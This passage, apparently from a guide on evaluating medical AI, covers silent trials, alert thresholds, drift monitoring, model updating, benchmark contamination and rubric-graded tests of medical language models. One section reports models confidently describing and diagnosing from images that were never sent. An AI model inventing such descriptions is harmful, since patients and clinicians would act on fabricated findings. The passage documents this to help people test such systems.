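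"Replaced" is therefore too strong. Tests at many outside hospitals can eliminate poor models and show how much the results of the others vary, as the range from 0.54 to 0.72 did for version 1. A modest local check of the threshold and predicted risks may be enough if that range is narrow and covers hospitals like the buyer's. But no published average can replace a hospital's own test when the range is wide, as it has been for both versions of the Epic model.

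## Local trials, monitoring and updating

Outside tests of a model don't show a hospital whether its own computer systems will supply the right data, or whether using the model will help its patients. The usual sequence is to run the model silently on live data, choose an alert threshold, compare care with and without the alerts, and then monitor the model for as long as staff use it. The American health system UPMC follows this order in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a 2026 trial protocol for opioid overdose warnings. UPMC tested the model silently for four months before a trial that randomises primary care practices to three groups.

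### Silent running

In a silent trial, the model scores real patients as they arrive, but the staff treating them do not see the scores. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to estimate each infant's chance of needing surgery for a blockage.

| Model | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
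|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-back fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Child's age and side of the kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Original, with images converted to JPEG | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained with the first trial's data, images converted | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

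In the first silent trial, the original model flagged every kidney. The researchers suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average instead of 61), but adding age and kidney side as inputs barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, which lose some detail in compression, and the new ones were PNGs, which don't. Testing on the held-back images in the first row could not have revealed this, because they were JPEGs too. The further gain in the last row was measured on different patients, so retraining may not explain all of it.

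*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported AUROC, PPV and similar measures, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against the truth about patients at the site. Formal guidelines for silent trials still did not exist in February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

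### Setting the threshold

Scores from a silent trial also show how many alerts each threshold would produce. Kwong and colleagues chose a threshold to catch 90% of blocked kidneys. After they fixed the images, the model caught 99% at that threshold but produced many false alarms, so the hospital could probably have used a higher one. A vendor's default is a poor guide, since the right threshold for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model varied widely between health systems.

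The overdose model flags patients whose risk would put them in the top 7.5% of its training cohort. This makes the workload predictable only if local patients resemble that cohort. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, instead start from the number of alarms staff can handle. Several of them work for a company that sells such software, but staff time does limit how many alarms a hospital can answer. Suppose an examination is worthwhile at a risk of 5%, but the response team has time only for patients above 12%. The hospital should then set the threshold at 12% and treat the unexamined patients between 5% and 12% as a reason to hire another nurse.

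### Why accurate predictions may not help patients

An alert helps only if staff were not already aware of the risk and they respond with effective treatment. Suppose 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate without the model, which flags 60 of them in time. Staff are already worried about 40 of the 60. They act on half of the other 20 alerts, and earlier treatment prevents deterioration in three of those ten patients. The model therefore reduces deterioration by 3%, despite having a sensitivity of 60%.

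In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested a model that displayed each patient's changing risk. They randomised 10,422 visits to an 85-bed heart ward in Virginia, by cluster, to usual care or to the display. The model's predictions were sound. In the group without the display, its AUROC was between 0.725 and 0.737 and it was well calibrated, as *Prospective validation of clinical deterioration predictive models prior to intensive care unit* (Keim-Malpass, Moorman and colleagues, 2024) had already reported. But patients with the display did not spend more hours free of events such as cardiac arrest or emergency transfer to intensive care than patients without it.

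The hospital trained staff to read the display but did not require any particular response to a rising score. The analysis also excluded the 11% of patients whom clinicians moved into or out of beds with displays, and sicker patients tended to move into those beds (Keim-Malpass and colleagues). The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from this display, but it could have missed a small one.

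*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women in Sweden's MASAI trial. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read each examination.

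| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, so they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate of interval cancers with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate without AI, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, so AI-supported screening passed. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

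The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer in the following two years. The others may be cancers that the next screening round would have caught or that would never have harmed anyone, and two years of follow-up cannot distinguish between these. The clearest benefit is that radiologists did 44% less reading without a loss of safety that the trial could detect.

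A trial of CONCERN, an early warning system for hospital wards, suggests that a model can work without changing the workflow. CONCERN gives staff a risk score and leaves the decision to them. In the trial, which covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital where staff had the score and 0.95% where they did not (NEJM Journal Watch). The score is based on how often and when nurses check a patient (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*). Alerts from the first Epic Sepsis Model mostly reflected the suspicions of the same doctor who received them, whereas CONCERN passes one nurse's worry on to the rest of the team, who may not know about it. A clinician's suspicion can therefore be a useful input if the alert reaches colleagues who are unaware of it.

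### Weaker evidence of benefit

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured patients' outcomes in real use. In one trial in Thailand, a model raised the share of septic patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review. The model's AUROC was 0.93, but the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, so a large effect on survival would be surprising.

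Published trials may also overstate the benefits of AI, because disappointing trials may be less likely to be published. In Han, Acosta and colleagues' *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, 70 of 86 trials reported a positive main result. A published trial of kidney injury alerts in 6,030 patients, however, found no reduction in its primary outcome, and the effects varied between centres (*Machine Learning Models for Point-of-Care Diagnostics of Acute Kidney Injury*).

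Without randomisation, the choice of comparison group can make an ineffective intervention look beneficial. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 patients who triggered an alert. Among those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the others. But a patient who had a cardiac arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, would apparently be counted in the second group. Staff may also have skipped patients they considered beyond help.

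If a hospital cannot randomise, a better option is to compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be almost equally ill. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* took this approach in a study of 9,938 patients at one hospital. The intervention was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and it partly reflects staff decisions about when to call the response team.

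### Drift and how to detect it

Drift is a distribution shift that occurs while a model is in use. A hospital can look for it in the model's inputs, its outputs or the patients' outcomes.

| Monitored data | What it can detect | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as averages, units and missing values | Broken data feeds, new equipment, different patients | Changes in risk among patients with the same inputs | Hours to days |
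| Outputs, such as the average score and alerts per day | Input changes large enough to alter the scores | The same changes in risk | Hours to days |
| Outcomes, such as calibration and PPV | Loss of accuracy from any cause | The cause itself, and effects of the alerts on outcomes | Weeks to years |

For the kidney model, checking file types would have exposed the fault at once, and so would counting alerts, since every kidney triggered one. Tracking outcomes would have taken far longer, because doctors scan these infants every few months, sometimes for years, before it is clear who needs surgery.

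The average risk of death after heart surgery predicted by the EuroSCORE model rose over a decade in which the actual death rate fell. Someone who monitored only the model's predictions would have wrongly concluded that surgery was getting more dangerous.

Outcome monitoring is slow partly because cases take time to accumulate. With 100 cases, the ratio of observed to predicted cases has a margin of error of about 20%. A ward with ten sepsis cases a month needs ten months to reach 100, and by then the problem may have changed again. It makes sense to check inputs and outputs daily, and outcomes as often as the number of cases allows.

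A dramatic event does not always make a model less accurate. The Virginia model was built five years before its trial began, and it kept its accuracy through the covid-19 pandemic. Retraining it in a hurry on a few months of data from unusual patients might well have made it worse.

### When alerts change the outcome

Monitoring outcomes becomes harder once the alerts work. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis under current care. The model flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100. When the hospital switches on the alerts, prompt treatment prevents 30 of those 60 cases.

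| | Silent running | Alerts switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 60 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 40 of 850 | 40 of 850 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Every measure has fallen because the model prevented 30 cases of sepsis. A monitoring team that saw only the right-hand column might switch the model off.

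Retraining could have the same effect less noticeably. Suppose the hospital alerts staff at a risk of 30%. A model retrained on the new records estimates a 20% risk for patients like the 150, so it no longer flags them, and the 30 cases return. After the next retraining, the estimate is back at 40% and the alerts resume. The retrained model's error is the same as that of the pneumonia models that treated asthma as protective, except that here an earlier version of the model prompted the treatment.

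The feedback can also have the opposite effect and make a harmful model look excellent, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) argues. Suppose a model divides 200 patients with advanced cancer into two equal groups. When everyone receives a demanding treatment, 70 of the 100 high-risk patients die within six months, compared with 20 of the 100 low-risk patients. Doctors see the predictions and stop treating the high-risk group to spare them a burden that looks pointless. But the treatment was helping, and without it 90 of the high-risk patients die within six months.

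| | Everyone treated | High-risk patients untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the high-risk group | 70 | 90 |
| Deaths in the low-risk group | 20 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The model has caused 20 additional deaths, and its AUROC has risen. A calibration check would reveal a problem, because the model predicted 70 deaths and 90 occurred. But the standard response is to recalibrate, which would raise the predicted risk to 90% and make treatment look even more pointless.

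van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the outcomes it predicts, and they call such a model useless for decisions. That is too strong as a general rule. A model can leave outcomes as they were and still save patients from unnecessary treatment, or save radiologists' time, as in MASAI. But the result does undermine the habit of treating stable calibration as proof that a model in use is doing good.

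### Measuring a model that affects care

The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts for some patients at random and measure the model's accuracy on them. The Virginia trial in effect did this, since alerts did not distort the accuracy figures from its control group.

In the sepsis example, withholding one alert in ten would leave 15 flagged patients per 1,000 without a warning, and about three of them would develop sepsis that an alert would have prevented. Fifteen patients are also too few for a precise estimate of risk. To measure the 40% risk to within five percentage points, the hospital would have to monitor almost 25,000 patients and withhold about 370 alerts, causing about 74 avoidable cases of sepsis. Few ethics committees would accept that for an alert known to work. Withholding alerts is much easier to justify before anyone knows whether they help, so a hospital should collect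 its clean data during the silent period and the first trial.

The alternative is to model the treatment. Let *A* = 0 mean that a patient did not receive early treatment and *Y* = 1 that the patient developed sepsis. The average risk without early treatment is then approximately

(1/n) Σ Yᵢ × 1[Aᵢ = 0] / P(A = 0 | Xᵢ)

where 1[Aᵢ = 0] is 1 for untreated patients and 0 for the rest. Each untreated patient stands in for similar patients who were treated. *AI as an intervention* recommends methods of this family, known as causal off-policy evaluation, for choosing between models with existing records.

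This calculation doesn't require withholding alerts from any patient, but it has two statistical drawbacks. The inputs *X* must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, but doctors often don't record their impressions. The estimate also becomes unstable as alerts become effective. If staff treat 95% of patients with a given score, each untreated patient counts as 20. If staff treat all of them, the data don't show what would have happened without treatment.

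### From a new intercept to a new model

If monitoring reveals a real loss of accuracy, the hospital should first look for a broken data feed. No statistical update would have been a sensible cure for the kidney model's file format. After that, the options in order of the data they need are:

| Update | What changes | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | One number | Risks that are too high or too low for everyone |
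| New intercept and slope | Two numbers | Risks that are also too extreme or too cautious |
| Refitting | All the weights, with the same inputs | Inputs that have become more or less important |
| Retraining | Potentially everything, including the inputs and type of model | New tests, new equipment, a poor original design |

By the end of its decade, EuroSCORE was predicting almost three times as many deaths as occurred. A new intercept would multiply every patient's odds of death by about 0.35, so a predicted risk of 20% would become about 8%. About a hundred deaths are enough to estimate the intercept roughly, whereas refitting needs enough cases to estimate every weight. Neither a new intercept nor a positive new slope changes how patients are ranked by risk, so if the AUROC has fallen sharply, the hospital needs one of the last two options.

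An update can improve a model on some cases but not others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography model on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but for interval cancers the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The update improved results for cancers that radiologists were already finding and made little difference for those they were missing. The MASAI trial used version 1.7, so a hospital that installs version 2.1 is relying on trial evidence for an earlier version.

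Some updates only seem better, because a hospital that picks the highest-scoring of many candidates is partly selecting for luck, as developers do when they tune on the test data. In the October preprint *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) proposes a stricter test. It divides the labelled patients into three parts, chooses the best candidate on two of them and measures its gain on the third, repeating this until each part has been used once to measure the gain. Resampling the patients gives a range for the gain, and the hospital accepts the update only if the lower end of that range exceeds a minimum set in advance.

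On 12 clinical tasks, 20.0% of the updates accepted under the usual rule were no better, or were worse, on separate data. With BRIDGE, the share was zero. However, the tasks came from only six sources, and when the analysis treated each source as a single observation, the confidence interval for the improvement included zero. Across all five of the study's collections, most of them not clinical, between 38% and 64% of accepted updates were false improvements when the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less. When the apparent gain was above two points, at most 4% were.

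BRIDGE protects against accepting an update that did well by chance, but not against feedback from alerts. If alerts have altered the outcomes in all three parts of the data, an update that learns the altered outcomes will pass. A small hospital may also have too few labelled patients to use the method, since the standard set-up used 2,430 per task.

One low-effort precaution is to keep the old version running silently beside the new one, as the four health systems did when they replaced version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model (Wong and colleagues). The comparison is not entirely fair to the new version, because only its alerts affect care, and any sepsis they prevent is counted as a false alarm.

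### How many hospitals test their models

Local testing is common but far from universal. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey in which 65% of hospitals used AI or predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to run these checks. A "yes" in the survey can mean anything from a full silent trial to a brief spreadsheet check, so the share of hospitals that would have noticed a fault like the kidney model's is probably lower.

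*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review from July 2026, found many papers calling for clear ownership, reporting channels and rules for retiring a model, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

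## Testing medical language models

A large language model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and its developers rarely publish a list of what that text contained. They usually test its medical ability on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. These tests can have the same faults as tests of sepsis scores and X-ray classifiers. The training text may include the test questions. Examination questions are also tidier and more complete than the accounts patients give. Developers also score the model alone, although a patient or doctor will have to interpret its answer.

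Current models score highly on medical examinations. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models in September 2026. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each scored 94.7% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from US medical licensing examinations, compared with 86.1% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87% for human experts. The best score on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance examinations, was 83.8%, below the experts' 90%. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores of 95.6% to 97.2% for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 on 793 questions from Japan's national examination.

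### Test questions in the training data

Popular benchmarks are widely copied online, so a model may have trained on the questions and their answers. This form of leakage is called contamination. Developers at a hospital can search their own data for patients who appear in both the training and test sets. Outsiders who test a language model usually can't search its training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in its answers.

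One way to check whether a model was trained on test items is to give it the first half of an item and ask it to continue. *MedFact* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese medical texts, did this with models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and found almost no overlap between their continuations and the real second halves. A long exact match would be strong evidence of contamination, but finding none is weaker evidence against it, because a model can learn an answer without being able to recite the question.

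In a reverse test, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed twelve of the models only the four answer options and asked them to write the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus produced a matching question for 26.8% of the items, and the weakest model for 9.3%. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. Even if memorisation caused that whole gap, it would add only about two points (0.25 × 7.4) to the score of a model that can reconstruct a quarter of the questions. The true effect could be smaller, since easy questions are also easier to reconstruct, or larger, since a model may have memorised answers to questions it cannot reconstruct.

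Benchmark creators can make contamination easier to detect. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) describes DyePack, which plants special items in a test set before release and flags models that respond to them. This method does not help with benchmarks that are already public.

Models can also be tested on questions that did not exist when they were trained. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online medical communities where verified doctors have replied. Of 38 models, 84% scored lower on cases posted after their training data ended. Yan and colleagues say this confirms a widespread risk of contamination, but newer cases may also depend on guidelines and drugs that appeared after training. Giving the models retrieved medical information recovered much of the loss, which fits that second explanation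 well.

Keeping the questions private also prevents contamination, but then outsiders cannot check the answer key, and keys can contain errors. All twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107, although no doctor confirmed this. Removing the 125 questions it flagged, including some that only the leading models disagreed on, did not change the models' ranking.

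### Changed and missing answer options

A model can also pick the correct option without being able to work out the answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions where a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct option.

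| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the case should score the same on both versions, because the medicine has not changed. But the altered question is harder, because choosing "none" requires rejecting every other option rather than just finding the best one. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how many points people would lose.

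Comparing the models with each other is fairer, since all six were tested with the same change. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are trained to reason at length before answering, lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four lost 26 to 38. All six models are now old, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

Newer models still depend on the options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them from 2,576 questions, the average score of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Lucky guesses explain little of this. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest, then

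k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.823, so k = 0.76

Guessing therefore accounts for about six of the 31 points. Some of the rest comes from eliminating implausible options, and patients don't supply options. But some questions make no sense without their options. One asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar, and a model could write many true statements that don't match the answer key, so the score of 50.9% probably understates what the models know.

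The test shows that multiple-choice scores overstate how well small models perform relative to larger ones. The larger model from each company scored 10.1 points higher than the smaller one when questions included answer options and 13.4 points higher when they didn't. Hospitals may prefer small models because they can run them on their own computers.

### Missing and swapped images

Many models also accept images, and the simplest test of whether a benchmark measures image reading is to remove them. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Each had five options, so chance was 20%. These are the results for GPT-5:

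| Options | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| In a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 scored almost twice as high as chance, but it lost this advantage when the familiar wrong options were removed, so the clue must have been in the set of options. The model may have memorised the questions, or the question writers may have chosen wrong answers that hint at the right one. The effect of reordering the options is less convincing, because it amounts to ten questions and the score rose after reordering when the model had the image.

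The researchers also swapped the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, although some of the new images may have been harder to read. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer. Refusals lower a model's score on the benchmark, even though a hospital would want them.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer models. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. That ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. By the same measure, GPT-5 kept 57% of its accuracy on Gu and colleagues' 175 questions (37.7/66.3), but only 38% of its accuracy above chance (17.7/46.3).

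Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-back questions, it beat every leading model they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on that benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model can read X-rays. This result doesn't prove that models ignore images, since the image clearly helped GPT-5 in the table above.

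The more immediate danger is that models describe images that nobody sent. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about missing images, the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from nonexistent images included heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, the software around the model should detect this and stop, because the model may answer anyway.

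### Rubric-scored conversations

Patients and doctors ask open questions, so newer benchmarks score written replies against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The best known is OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The score is

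(points for all criteria met) / (total of the positive points)

where harmful statements earn negative points. HealthBench Professional applies the idea to 525 conversations with clinicians and adjusts for the length of the reply (*InclusionMed* (2026)).

A rubric catches only the errors its writers anticipated. Suppose a reply about a child's fever earns five points for recommending paracetamol and three for saying when to call a doctor, and loses six for recommending antibiotics. A reply that does the first two but recommends a hundred times the safe dose still scores 8 out of 8.

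In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often scoring rubrics miss clinical errors. They had one model insert a single clinical error into another model's reply, then scored both versions. On three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time on HealthBench, where chance is 50%. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, did little better than chance. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They all agreed that a wrong dose could have this effect, but the rubrics were especially poor at detecting wrong doses.

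These planted errors may differ from the ones models make unprompted. Checking each claim against search results caught about 78% of a sample of errors that the rubrics had missed. But the same check flagged claims in 55% of the original replies, and nobody verified how many of those claims were wrong.

### Models as graders

Using a model as the grader adds another source of error. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but this is a modest standard, since *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

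A grader can agree well with physicians and still score differently from another grader. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma-4-31B matched physicians' judgements slightly better than other physicians did. But it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for individual conversations, and the difference varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction could remove it. Researchers therefore cannot fairly compare a score from one grader with a published score from another. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, every candidate grader was stricter than the physicians' agreed judgements.

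In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of real Chinese online consultations, three grader models from different companies gave average scores within 3% of one another and agreed with physicians about as much as with each other. However, they graded replies from only one model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test could not show whether a grader favours models from its own company. Such a bias could have affected *LiveMedBench*, where GPT-4.1 did the grading and GPT-5.2, also from OpenAI, came first with 39.2%. *JHealthBench-L* sensibly guards against this by reporting a model's rank under a second grader whenever the first comes from the same developer.

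Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of rubrics made model graders agree more with each other but not more with people. Researchers therefore need to check a sample of the grades against clinicians' judgments. Nananukul and Kejriwal did check their grader, Claude Sonnet 5, but their expert was a veterinarian, who agreed with 49 of the 50 decisions.

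### A disputed test of emergency advice

The format of a test can matter as much as the grader. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, and reported that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. About 40 million people were using the tool daily within weeks of its release, according to OpenAI figures cited in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

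In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object that this figure comes from only four cases, each tested in 16 versions. The test also made the model choose a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. In their own version of an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all 25 runs in both formats.

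They then ran the 60 original cases through six models, including GPT-5.4, and the advantage of free answers disappeared.

| Format | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Too little urgency, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

All the free-text answers counted as not urgent enough told the patient to get care the same day. The model graders placed this advice in the category "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now", so some of the apparent failures come from forcing advice into four categories. This does not fully excuse the models, because a patient with a severe asthma attack should not wait until the afternoon. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results show that 51.6% is not a reliable estimate for chatbots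 in general but do not provide a better one for that product.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used a larger set of cases, with 112 descriptions of psychiatric problems. The chatbots, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, underestimated the urgency of 5.5% or 6.7% of emergencies, depending on the analysis. These rates are much lower than the 51.6% in the Mount Sinai study, but the cases were different, so the gap does not measure improvement since then.

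### People using chatbots

These tests all leave out the person asking for help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Participants read a description of a medical problem, named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

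| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

GPT-4o's score fell by 29 points between the first row and the second, and by at least another 31 between the second and the third. The first drop was partly due to people leaving out important details. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The second drop was partly due to participants being poor at choosing between the conditions the models mentioned. The models typically mentioned about two, and only a third of those mentioned were correct.

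The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for participants without a chatbot as for those with one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. The models' scores on MedQA questions about the same conditions did not predict how well people did when using the models. Simulated patients, played by a language model, were not much better as predictors. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results for each scenario had no relationship with those of real people.

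The participants were acting out a written scenario, and someone with real symptoms might describe them better or, if frightened, worse. The study took place in 2024, and its three models are now obsolete. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but they differ greatly in when they ask. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave incomplete cases to a Qwen, a Gemini and a GPT model, and any two of them disagreed on whether to answer, ask or defer in 33.5% to 61.5% of cases, depending on the pair. After asking a question, the Qwen model decided more often if it received relevant information than if it received random information (68% compared with 57%), but its decisions were no more accurate.

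Language models can also mislead doctors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on skin problems with advice from a model, without telling them beforehand that some of its answers were wrong. The advice made them more accurate overall, but they also followed some of the model's errors. A test in which the model was always right would not have revealed this harm.

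Trials with real patients are only beginning. In October 2026, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* reported a study at one hospital, funded by Google's parent company. Physicians watched every conversation. None met the preset safety criteria for halting, but the physicians stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. With 98 patients, the true rate of unsafe conversations could still be about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a nurse would have taken better histories.

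## Appraising a published study or a marketed product

Someone deciding whether to trust a model often has only a paper or a sales brochure to judge it by. A reporting guideline lists what researchers should tell their readers, while a risk-of-bias tool helps readers judge whether the work was sound. People often confuse the two, and authors sometimes cite a completed reporting checklist as if it proved the study was sound.

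### What reporting guidelines do

TRIPOD+AI applies to studies that develop or test a prediction model, whether the model is a short formula or a neural network. It has a 27-item checklist for the paper and a 13-item one for the abstract, and it replaces the 2015 version, which Collins and colleagues say should no longer be used. STARD-AI applies to studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI-based tests, so a study of an X-ray classifier may need both. Its 2021 protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared when no AI-specific guideline existed, which made studies hard to judge or compare.

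*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a way to score how completely a paper follows the checklist. A high score means that readers can see what the researchers did. A paper could clearly describe how its researchers duplicated the septic patients, then split the data, then reported the best of 40 models on the test set, and the result would still be invalid.

Poor reporting is still a warning sign because it can hide faults like these, and readers can seldom check for themselves. *A critical moment in machine learning in medicine* (Ciobanu-Caraus, Aicher and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of machine-learning conference papers from 2017 to 2019, in which only 21% of the health care papers shared their code.

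### How PROBAST+AI reaches a judgement

A reader using PROBAST+AI first defines their own purpose by specifying the patients, outcome, moment and setting. The reader then decides whether the study develops a model, tests one or does both, because the tool has separate parts for development and testing. The development part has 16 questions about how well the researchers built the model, and the testing part has 18 about whether the reported performance is likely to be biased. Both parts cover the same four domains.

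| Domain | What the questions cover | A fault they should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Suitable source and design; exclusions that leave a representative dataset | Covid-19 X-rays from one source and healthy ones from another |
| Predictors | Same measurement for everyone, without knowledge of the outcome; available at the moment of use | Predicting death from billing codes assigned after discharge |
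| Outcome | Sound definition, applied to everyone alike and without using the inputs; suitable time interval | Using medical costs to represent the need for care |
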